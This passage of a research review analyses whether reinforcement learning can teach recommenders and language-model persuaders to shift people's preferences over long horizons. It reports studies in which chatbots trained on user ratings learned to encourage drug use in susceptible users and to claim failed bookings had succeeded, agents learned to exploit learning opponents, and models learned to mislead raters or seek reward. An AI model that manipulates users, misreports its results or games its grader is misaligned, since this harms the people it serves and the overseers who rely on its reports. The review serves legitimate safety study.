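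This is the cleanest evidence in these studies that a longer horizon can itself produce more preference change. But the strategy was not very hard to find. The reward arrived within ten steps, the agent had only six kinds of feed to choose from, and training took less than half an hour on a laptop. The myopic agent moved people the same way, so immediate rewards seem to have favored the strategy already. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that it may not do so in real settings.

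Both of those agents trained directly on users whose behavior the researchers had written by hand. In another experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained a long-horizon agent entirely on users simulated by a neural network. They first recorded 10,000 ten-step histories of the hand-written users and trained the network on 7,500 of them to predict users' choices and infer their tastes. When they tested the agent on the hand-written users, it earned an engagement of 6.40, compared with 5.71 for the myopic agent and 7.49 from direct training. Its items scored −1.24 when judged by the users' initial tastes.

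An agent could therefore use an imperfect user model to find a preference shift that also worked outside the model. But the network had unusually helpful data. In half of the histories, the recommender had picked a kind of content at random at every step, so the records covered many ways of influencing people. The researchers also gave the network the exact rule by which tastes determine choices, which nobody knows for real people. The network's predictions were still nearly as good with a somewhat inaccurate version of that rule.

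*Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reached what looks like the opposite result. Pantea tested two deep Q-learning recommenders, with an ordinary Q-learning agent and a random one as controls. Each recommender offered two items at a time. Users had limited time, and high-quality items restored some of it, so recommending them would lengthen the session. After 12,000 training steps, the better agent got 9% to 14% more engagement than the random one by matching users' current interests. The average quality of the items users consumed was about the same for every agent that learned, at 0.66 to 0.68, and Pantea concluded that the agents behaved myopically.

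The discount factor was 0.5, which Pantea calls moderate, so a reward ten items later counts for about a thousandth of its value. Sessions lasted at least about 100 items, and the extra time from a good item came at the end, so the agents had almost no incentive to lengthen sessions. Pantea recommends testing other discount factors but did not test any.

The thesis also provides little evidence about steering tastes, because of how the simulated user's interests changed. At random moments, three of the user's 20 interests moved up or down. The recommended item affected how far they moved, but the odds of moving up depended only on how strong the interest already was, so an agent with a longer horizon would have had little control over the direction.

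A rule can also make preferences shift so easily that there is nothing to discover. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyze one mathematically. They represent tastes and items as directions, and each recommendation pulls a person toward an item they like or pushes them away from one they dislike. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between a person's taste and an item they like, showing them that item repeatedly gives

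$$\tan\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\tan\theta_t}{1+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast people change. With $\eta=0.1$, someone who starts 60 degrees away from an item is within 10 degrees of it after 24 showings.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly recommending any one item the person mildly likes is nearly optimal. The total reward lost compared with perfect recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the run. In their model, even a crude recommender with no foresight would transform people's tastes, and an agent with a long horizon could earn hardly any more reward.

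### Learning to steer another learner

Simulated users follow a fixed rule. Research on *opponent shaping* replaces the user with a second learning algorithm, whose behavior changes as it trains on its own rewards. The first algorithm tries to influence what the second one learns.

The usual test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two *naive* learners, each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, typically end up defecting against each other forever. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method called LOLA that avoids this. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two agents' weights, a naive learner improves its value $V_1(w_1,w_2)$ against the opponent as it is now. LOLA instead improves

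$$V_1\big(w_1,\;w_2+\Delta w_2(w_1)\big),$$

where $\Delta w_2$ is the opponent's next learning update. That update depends on how the first agent plays, so LOLA can take into account what its behavior will teach the opponent. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, in which each repeats the other's last move, and so they cooperated.

LOLA's formula contains the opponent's learning rule, so the agent does not have to discover that its opponent learns. The formula also accounts for only the opponent's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes both limits by treating the whole series of episodes as one long reinforcement learning problem, in which each step is an entire episode of the game and the state includes how the opponent currently plays. The agent does not need to know how the opponent learns. It tries different ways of playing and finds out which ones lead to better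 results in later episodes.

*Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the usual training schedule. The two agents play a series of episodes, called a trial. The opponent updates its weights after every episode, while the shaping agent learns only at the end of the trial, from the total reward. The shaping agent is in the same position as a recommender whose objective covers months of a user's life, except that its opponent changes quickly and its reward arrives in seconds.

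Under these conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning learns to exploit a naive learner. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), the model-free method earned an average of −0.6 per step in a prisoner's dilemma while its opponent got −2.3. Mutual defection would have given each player −2. A simpler version called Shaper, which uses a single network with a memory, earned −0.1 and left its opponent with −2.8. The opponent had learned to keep cooperating while being exploited. The outcome is better when both agents are shapers. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), two model-free shapers trained against each other learn to reciprocate.

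Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, extended this to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, and both trained with PPO. Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated after each episode, while the shaping agent learned from its total reward over all 100 rounds. In the control condition, two naive learners settled on mutual defection. The shaping agent steered its opponent into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, and toward cooperation in games where both players could gain.

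The shaping agent had a longer horizon than the naive learners in the control condition. Its prompt also included a running count of every outcome in the trial, whereas a naive learner saw only the last round. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore show that the combination works, but they don't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the memory.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning against a varied set of opponents, without the special schedule used in earlier work. They did not tell the agents that their opponents could learn. The agents learned to identify their opponent during an episode and adapt to it without any change to their weights. This made them open to extortion, because an opponent could influence how they adapted. Agents then learned to shape one another,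 and the mutual pressure led to cooperation.

In all this work, a shaped opponent changes its behavior, but the game still rewards it for the same outcomes. Opponent shaping is therefore more direct evidence about influencing behavior over several episodes than about changing what someone wants. It is relevant because agents learned to give up reward in one episode to change how another learner would act in the next, without any model of how that learner worked.

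### How difficult were the strategies?

The table compares the experiments in which agents did learn to exert influence.

| Experiment | Delay between influence and payoff | Does one influencing step pay by itself? | What the designers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 1 step | Yes | A fixed reward for cooperating, one step later |
| Krueger and colleagues, news feed | About 10 steps at first | Yes, slightly | Interest rises in anything a user sees |
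| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Up to 29 steps | Yes, if enough steps remain | Polarized users click more, and the algorithm is certain to converge |
| Carroll and colleagues | Up to 9 steps | Probably | Users are most profitable at one point on the circle |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | From 1 round to 4 later episodes | Partly, since each move affects the opponent's next update | A memory and a reward that cover the whole trial |

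In each experiment, the designers left the influencing policy for the agent to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans specified that opposing articles polarize users, and their agent learned to identify a user's leaning, polarize them, and then switch sides at about the right time. The designers did ensure that some shift would increase the agent's reward within one short episode. In the three recommender simulations, the shift was also gradual.

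Polarizing a user would be harder to learn if the user's preferences changed all at once after a long run of articles. Suppose a strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation became polarized only after ten right-wing articles in a row, and then jumped straight to a 0.75 chance of clicking on left-wing ones. Polarizing this user would still be optimal, with about 16 expected clicks instead of 12. But an agent that chose sources at random would begin an episode with ten right-wing articles only once in about 59,000 attempts, and until then each right-wing article would appear to lose 0.3 clicks. Tabular Q-learning would still find the plan eventually, but only if it kept exploring.

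Most of these experiments used very little computing power and tiny neural networks or none, so they don't set an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can discover. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest trying longer episodes and users whose tastes also change for reasons outside the feed. Those outside changes would make it harder for the agent to learn which recommendations had caused a shift.

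## Experiments with language models trained to persuade

A language model can replace a hand-written simulated user. The researcher writes a description of a person instead of an equation for tastes, and the model produces that person's replies, ratings and decisions. This allows training on ordinary conversation and provides a numerical reading of the simulated person's attitude after every message, which no real user can give. If the reading is accurate, a persuader could learn from a change in attitude immediately, instead of waiting for the reward that the change eventually brings.

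### Influence that pays off at once

The early experiments used simpler rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Despite earlier safety training, within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use among therapy users who wanted support for it, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2% of therapy users rewarded it for encouraging drug use, it learned to recognize those users from context and behaved appropriately with everyone else. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

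Most of this influence was rewarded immediately. In the therapy and political conversations, which supplied 70% of the 128,000 starting prompts, an episode was a single response followed by a rating. Booking and advice conversations had two steps, so a reward could come at most one step later. In the advice conversations, which came closest to a delayed reward, the chatbot encouraged a simulated user to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the user enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues had written the simulation to work this way and call the setup unrealistic.

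Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became so unstable that harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

*ToMAP* (2025), a method for training persuaders against simulated opponents, avoids long horizons for a similar reason. Optimizing over several rounds proved difficult, so it treats each turn as a separate task and rewards the change in attitude that follows. A question therefore earns no extra reward for helping the persuader three turns later.

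Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to change how strongly a simulated listener supported a claim. The listener rated its support on a seven-point scale, and the reward was the rise in that rating. They describe each training episode as one message and one response, but they also tested the persuader over three rounds. The table shows the average gains in those longer tests.

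| Simulated listener | Gain before training | Gain after PPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped with all three listeners, so the persuader had not merely learned the quirks of one. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before training, the same persuader shifted Mistral's opinions six times as far as Llama's. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review transcripts, and they found the Llama listener's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. This suggests that the listener was plausible, but the reviewers were judging the model's reactions, and the arguments might not have persuaded the reviewers themselves.

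### A reward for every change in belief

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a persuader over whole conversations. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a treatment protocol he helped to pioneer. A language model plays the person to be persuaded, called the persuadee, and follows a profile that the persuader can't see. The profile gives the persuadee's reason for resisting, which might be a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. The persuader has to work out this reason from the conversation.

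At the end of the conversation, the persuader receives an *outcome reward* of 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A separate model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the quality of the persuader's strategy.

Liu and colleagues combined this with *process rewards*, which score each turn along the way. After every reply, their program copies the conversation and asks the persuadee three yes/no questions:

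- whether the persuader has understood its worries
- whether the persuader is persuasive
- whether it has become more open to the proposal

The program doesn't need a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and subtracts one from the other. It then discards the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation. The average of the three differences is the belief score $B_t$, which ranges from −1 to 1. The reward for turn $t$ is

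$$r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Over a conversation of $T$ turns, these rewards add up to

$$\frac{(B_1-B_0)+(B_2-B_1)+\cdots+(B_T-B_{T-1})}{2}=\frac{B_T-B_0}{2}.$$

Every belief score except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The persuader therefore can't collect more reward by prolonging the conversation or by repeatedly lowering and raising the persuadee's opinion.

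In one test conversation, a laboratory manager tries to persuade the lab's head to replicate a result before publishing it. The head has a hidden profile that specifies resistance to pressure of any kind.

| Turn | What the persuader does | Belief score afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what lies behind the concern | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Presents the plan as a matter of credibility | −0.98 | 0.01 |
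| 3 | Offers a specific 30-day plan | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Leaves the decision to the lab's head | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and wins acceptance | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The first question brought no immediate reward, but it may have made the later offer possible. Liu and colleagues therefore credit each message with the belief changes from that turn onward, in addition to the outcome. But a pointless opening question followed by the same offer would get the same credit. The learner still has to compare many conversations to tell useful openings from useless ones, so process rewards reduce the credit-assignment problem but do not remove it.

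The readings were also mostly all-or-nothing. On a scale from −1 to 1, 83% of those for individual questions were above 0.95 or below −0.95. If a preference shift has a threshold, the early steps toward it could therefore earn almost no immediate reward.

### Why belief rewards can favor the wrong policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of added reward can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The reward for each step must be the change in some score of the agent's situation. In tasks that end, every ending must also have the same score, so that the added rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Liu and colleagues' belief rewards are changes in a score, but conversations end at different scores, so the total depends on the policy.

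For example, suppose every persuadee starts with a belief of −1. One policy wins full acceptance in 55% of conversations and gets no decision in the rest, for an average outcome reward of 1.2. Another always wins conditional acceptance, for a lower outcome reward of 1.0. If the first policy leaves the average belief at 0.4 and the second leaves it at 0.9, their belief rewards total 0.70 and 0.95. Adding these at full weight puts the second policy ahead, by 1.95 to 1.90. At half weight, the first policy stays ahead, by 1.55 to about 1.48.

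Liu and colleagues ran the same training with belief rewards at three weights. The best version from each run gained full acceptance in 35.8% of test conversations at weight 0, 52.5% at 0.5 and 30.0% at 1. At weight 1, the persuader raised belief as much as the one trained at 0.5 but got far fewer commitments. Of all the persuader's moves, spelling out who would do what, and when, was most strongly associated with acceptance, but it also had the most negative association with belief rewards. Asking about the persuadee's concerns had the strongest positive association with belief rewards and no significant association with acceptance.

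A developer could easily have chosen the wrong weight, because the run at weight 1 had the highest acceptance rate in training.

### What the belief rewards added

Conversations lasted at most 6 turns in training and 10 in testing. The table shows the percentage of 120 test scenarios with each outcome. The trained persuaders all started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
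|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on belief and outcome rewards | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
| Trained on outcome rewards, including the strategy score | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Trained on outcome rewards without the strategy score | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Trained on belief rewards alone | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training | 25.8 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 |
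| The 4-billion-parameter model before training | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |

Belief rewards mainly turned undecided conversations into acceptances. They helped partly because GRPO compares four attempts at the same scenario. If all four end the same way, the outcome reward provides no learning signal. This happened in 21% of groups in the run without belief rewards. In the run with weight 0.5, the belief rewards still differed between attempts in 83% of such groups.

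The size of the advantage is uncertain. Liu and colleagues trained each version once and compared the best checkpoints on the same 120 scenarios. With that many scenarios, chance alone could move each acceptance rate by about nine points in either direction. The same model also played the persuadee in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap in their survey of long-running agents, because training rewards and tests that share assumptions about what counts as progress can share the same errors.

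Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the persuader on two other models in 60 scenarios. It won full acceptance in 75% of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the untrained persuaders in both cases. The skill therefore transferred between language models, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on people.

The instructions given to every persuader also suggested part of the strategy that the trained persuader used. They advised it to ask about the other person's concerns before arguing and to switch arguments when one failed. In training, the persuader learned to open by asking about concerns, which it did about 80% of the time, and then to move on to specific plans. Training taught the model to follow the advice in its instructions much better, which is easier than discovering the strategy by trial and error.

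The simulated persuadee was also instructed to reject any request outside its values, so the persuader had to find arguments that fit what the persuadee already cared about. The persuader's success shows that reinforcement learning can improve persuasion over several turns, but in this simulation, changing the persuadee's values could not help the persuader succeed.

### Conversations of up to thirty turns

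Emotional-support conversations can be longer, and the benefit of a response that helps someone open up may appear only several turns later. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) trained chatbots to support simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns for smaller models and 30 for larger ones. In the simulation, three numbers represent how much understanding, comfort and encouragement a user still needs. A judge model updates these numbers after each response, and the reward is the reduction in their combined distance from zero.

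Their method credited a response with its immediate effect and the discounted total of later improvements. It evaluated the later improvements by comparing, turn by turn, four conversations that began the same way. GRPO used the same rewards but added them into one score for the whole conversation. A third method credited each response only with its immediate effect.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate effect only | MICA |
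|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

These scores come from a benchmark for emotional support. All the trained versions had the same information about each turn, so the differences between their scores show how much it matters which response gets the credit. For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from keeping each turn's reward separate. Counting later effects helped further, although the discount factor of 0.95 reduced the weight of an improvement 20 turns away to about 36%.

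Zhang and colleagues call their reliance on frequent feedback from the simulation a key limitation, because such feedback is hard to get in many real settings. Their rewards measure whether a user's emotional needs have been met, not whether the user's preferences have changed.

### Do simulated people change their minds realistically?

A persuader trained in simulation is useful only if its arguments affect real people roughly as they affect simulated ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulations turn by turn, using a framework called PersuasionTrace. People discussed a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. They rated their agreement with the claim before the conversation, after every message and at the end.

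In 84 of these conversations, people's beliefs followed two broad patterns. In 44, they barely moved, shifting by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, they moved by an average of 0.44, changing a lot early on and then moving partway back. A reward based on the first big change would therefore overestimate the effect in the second group, even within one short conversation.

Moore and colleagues then tested three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second also received a list of related beliefs and the connections between them. The third stored those beliefs as probabilities in a *Bayesian network*, a model in which a change in one belief can alter others. A language model identified the arguments in each message and wrote the replies, while fixed rules updated the probabilities.

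The three predicted people's beliefs after a conversation about equally well, with average errors between 0.143 and 0.146. Using another person with similar starting beliefs gave a slightly larger error of 0.151. But when a language model rated how humanlike the conversations were, the Bayesian network's scored 81 out of 100, about the same as the 80 for conversations with real people, while the other two scored about 64.

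The largest difference appeared when a deliberately simple persuader repeated that the claim was true or false. Both ordinary language-model listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. The opposite was true of the Bayesian network. In one case, GPT-5 left a language-model listener's belief about internet censorship at about 0.03, while repetition moved it to 0.92. The experiments on the illusory truth effect found that repetition also makes statements seem truer to people, but only slightly.

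When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders against each simulated listener, the simple persuader came second with the ordinary language model, first with the model that had the list of beliefs, and last with the Bayesian network. A learner trained against either of the first two listeners could score well by repeating itself and might never learn to argue, even though both listeners had predicted people's final beliefs about as well as the network had. Liu and colleagues guard against this shortcut by instructing their persuadee to end repetitive conversations, but it could still have other weaknesses that a persuader would find.

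Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who used AI agents for the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic as users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and tried to narrow it by combining simulators with complementary strengths.

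Training against several kinds of simulated listener may make a policy less dependent on the errors of any one. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained against listeners that weighed evidence in different ways changed beliefs more in tests than persuaders trained only against ideally rational listeners. But variety does not help with an error that all the simulators share, such as being too cooperative. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), most work that trains assistants on simulated users still relies on role-playing language models, despite growing evidence that they are more predictable and cooperative than people.

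Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can find weaknesses in real people's judgment. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions. However, the misleading answers earned a reward as soon as someone rated them.

### Weeks, months and years

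To model slow preference shifts, a simulator must also accurately reproduce how people change over time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) used a survey in which people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. On average, their answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint on 8.1% of questions. Existing methods of simulating the respondents with one language model produced such switches 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, so a simulated survey would show opinion changes that had not happened. A new method lowered the rate to 7.4%. The simulated people answered twice without ten days of experience in between, so this tests the stability of their answers.

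In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) simulated six workdays for 300 imaginary employees. Language models rated the employees' engagement, creativity and trust, and the results were compared with published findings about people. On average, the models reproduced the direction of known relationships, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged, 84% of the time. But they did not reproduce how individuals' states varied together from day to day, and these changes within one person matter more for preference shifts than the differences between people. Larger models were not consistently more realistic.

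In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict Americans' survey answers in 2019 from the same people's answers between 1986 and 2011. In a controlled series of small models, more computing power steadily raised the probability they assigned to the correct answers. But among 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the share of correct predictions did not improve much with scale. Larger systems might do better, but predicting how a particular message will change someone would still be harder than predicting how they will change, because it requires comparing their views with and without the message, and the survey records only one outcome.

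A simulated person's stated beliefs can also stop matching their behavior. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models described their assigned personalities consistently throughout a conversation, but observers saw less and less of those personalities in what the models wrote. A reward based on yes/no questions would not reflect such a change if the answers stayed the same.

### What a better user model could solve

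The argument for simulation is that conversations can be run quickly and repeated many times. Liu and colleagues' best persuader needed only 60 updates, each based on 64 conversations, or 3,840 conversations in total. The belief formula isn't limited to six turns, so the same method could cover a year of contact if the simulator were realistic.

In the earlier example of a slow preference shift, an accurate simulator would help as much as an accurate critic, cutting the episodes needed for each option from about 3,200 to about 32. However, someone first has to establish how much the shift adds to later rewards. If influence added 0.005 to the reward in each of the next 100 sessions, instead of 0.01, it would only make up for the initial loss of 0.5, with no net gain.

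Telling these two possibilities apart in real people still takes about 3,200 episodes of each option, because the difference in total reward is again 0.5 and the noise is the same. With a user model, this part of the credit-assignment problem has to be solved when building the simulator instead of when training the policy.

A simulator can still save a lot of measurement, because a company would need to measure the effect only once and could then use the simulator to train many policies. The company could also combine evidence from experiments, old logs and psychological research. But training will push a policy toward whatever the simulator rewards most, and that may be an influence whose effect the simulator overestimates. The simulator's average accuracy is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the strategy the policy learns.

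A company could use a trained persuader even though nobody can read a living person's beliefs from word probabilities, because the belief readings are needed only during training and the finished policy responds to what people write. The company does lack a comparable way to check the simulator's readings against real people. It could ask people for their opinion after every message, as Moore and colleagues did, but repeated questions may change the answers. It could also release the persuader, measure what people do later and correct the simulator, but if the influence takes a year to affect behavior, each correction would take a year.

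## Evidence on prior knowledge and adaptation within the conversation

A company that cannot wait a year for each correction might instead rely on what a language model has already learned about people. The model's training text includes sales manuals, campaign memoirs and accounts of how people joined cults, so it need not discover how to influence people by trying actions at random. Reinforcement learning would then only have to make influential behavior more frequent, and the model could adapt its approach to each person during the conversation. If all of this held, the model could easily produce a ten-step plan that random exploration would never find.

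The claim about reading is plausible for conversations. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 substantially changed the beliefs of nearly half the participants in a single sitting. The claim is weaker for slow shifts. Many books describe how a salesman closes a deal, but few texts record which series of videos turned a casual viewer into a devoted one over six months, and platforms hold the logs that would show this. The claim doesn't apply to a recommender trained only on clicks, because it isn't trained on text.

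### Training strengthens what the policy already does

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that a trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward itself. An agent that has never tried an action has never received reward for it, so training does not push the agent toward that action, however much reward it would bring.

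In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) uses *cognitive pattern* to mean a computation that influences what an AI does. One example, originally from Turner, is a rule that makes a robot grab any trash near the center of its view. Training makes some patterns more influential and others less.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* puts this in exact form. Let $s$ be 1 if a reply shows some trait and 0 if it does not, and let $\omega$ be the reply's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The share of replies with the trait then changes by

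$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)=p(\bar\omega-1),$$

where $p$ is the share before the update and $\bar\omega$ is the average of $\omega$ among replies that have the trait. Biologists know the first part as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. If an update makes influencing replies 10% more likely, their share rises from 20% to 22%, or from 0.01% to 0.011%. If the share is zero, it stays at zero.

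A language model gives almost any reply some tiny probability, so in practice the number of samples limits which replies appear in training. A reply with a probability of 0.01% appears in only about one in twenty batches of 512 samples. But a reply's probability can change without the reply appearing, because all replies depend on the same weights. Rewarding flattery in a first message may make flattery in a tenth message more likely too. Turner's point therefore doesn't imply that training can only teach the model to repeat what it has already written.

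In an experiment from the same paper, a small language model learned a behavior that nobody had set out to reward. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and received a reward only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it learned to ignore them. This is probably because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a weak model does better by following a hint that is right half the time.

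A chatbot could pick up a persuasive habit in the same way, without anyone rewarding persuasion. But in the experiment, the model was rewarded for following a hint on that same question, which gives no reason to expect training to favor a habit that is rewarded months later.

### Does reinforcement learning create strategies or amplify them?

If training mostly strengthens existing behavior, its results depend heavily on what the starting model can already do. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems, and the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers were still debating in October 2026 whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

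An influential 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues supported amplification. According to *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers were right in a larger share of their attempts than the original models. But with about a thousand attempts per problem, the original models solved more of the problems at least once.

Later studies found similar results:

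- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. In repeated sampling, the untrained model got 23.5% right with one attempt, 78% within 8 attempts and all 29 within 64.
- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.
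- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the largest gains came from choosing among reasoning strategies that the pretraining data already contained. No new patterns emerged.

However, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two 2025 papers reporting that prolonged training, or carefully designed tasks that combine known skills, can produce behaviors that the base model does not show even with extensive sampling. A commenter on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* also mentioned one of these papers, *ProRL*, and added that AlphaZero became superhuman at games starting with no knowledge, so reinforcement learning can clearly create skills. In principle, it could teach an untrained language model mathematics from scratch, but rewards would be so rare that training would take impossibly long. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more training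 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by distinguishing whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution from whether it can perform the individual steps. Reinforcement learning can amplify complete solutions that already appear occasionally. If the model can perform the steps but almost never combines them, training with a reward only at the end has little to strengthen. In the paper's synthetic experiments, this kind of training improved only models that could already produce some successes. After a model had been shown how to combine steps, the same training produced large gains.

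To improve persuasion within one conversation, training may only need to amplify skills the model already has. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the small persuader won full acceptance in 5% of conversations before training and 52.5% after. If its initial chance had been 5% in every scenario, it would have succeeded at least once in 64 attempts in about 96% of scenarios. By pass@k, the measure used for mathematics, it already had the skill. But nobody can try to persuade the same person 64 times from the same starting point, so the higher success rate on the first attempt affects that person far more than it affects a pass@k curve.

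In a long campaign, the model is more likely to know the steps but not combine them. If a chatbot makes the right influencing move in 5% of its conversations with someone, and a shift requires ten such moves in a row, it would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. A model that makes the right move 80% of the time has a realistic chance, as an earlier calculation showed, but knowing the moves from reading does not guarantee a rate close to that. Training could raise the rate first if each move is rewarded separately. If only the tenth move is rewarded, the higher rate has to come from another source, such as human-written examples of whole campaigns or instructions that lay out the plan.

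A model's performance before training also doesn't show how quickly it will learn. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the reasoning examples it used to prepare its model for reinforcement learning, making them more concise and less reliant on templates. The model's starting score for conversation quality did not change, but the score then improved much faster under the same training. A developer who tested a model's persuasiveness only before training could therefore underestimate how persuasive it would become.

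### Reward-seeking as a general strategy

A model could also get around the need for exploration by thinking about what its grader will reward and then doing that, even in new situations. It could try to shift someone's preferences without ever having done so before, just by realizing that this would raise its score. Researchers call this habit *reward-seeking*.

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when training would produce reward-seeking reasoning. The model divides training attempts into those with such reasoning and those without. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and both can eventually reach the same ceiling. Reward-seeking might start with an advantage, for example because thinking about how a test works helps to pass it. But if reward-seeking is rare, the attempts without it get nearly all the practice, and their success rate may catch up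 before reward-seeking has spread, after which training no longer favors it.

A simplified version shows why the starting rate matters so much. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that use reward-seeking reasoning, $g$ its current advantage in success rate, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. A policy gradient raises the log-odds of such reasoning at the rate $\alpha p(1-p)g$. While $p$ is small, this means

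$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx\alpha g p^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}\approx\frac{1}{p_0}-\alpha G(t),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share and $G(t)$ is the advantage added up over time. Reward-seeking takes over only if $\alpha G$ reaches about $1/p_0$. Since $g$ shrinks to zero as ordinary skill catches up, $\alpha G$ has an upper limit. If that limit is 2 in a single training environment, reasoning that starts out in 1% of attempts falls far short of the 100 it needs.

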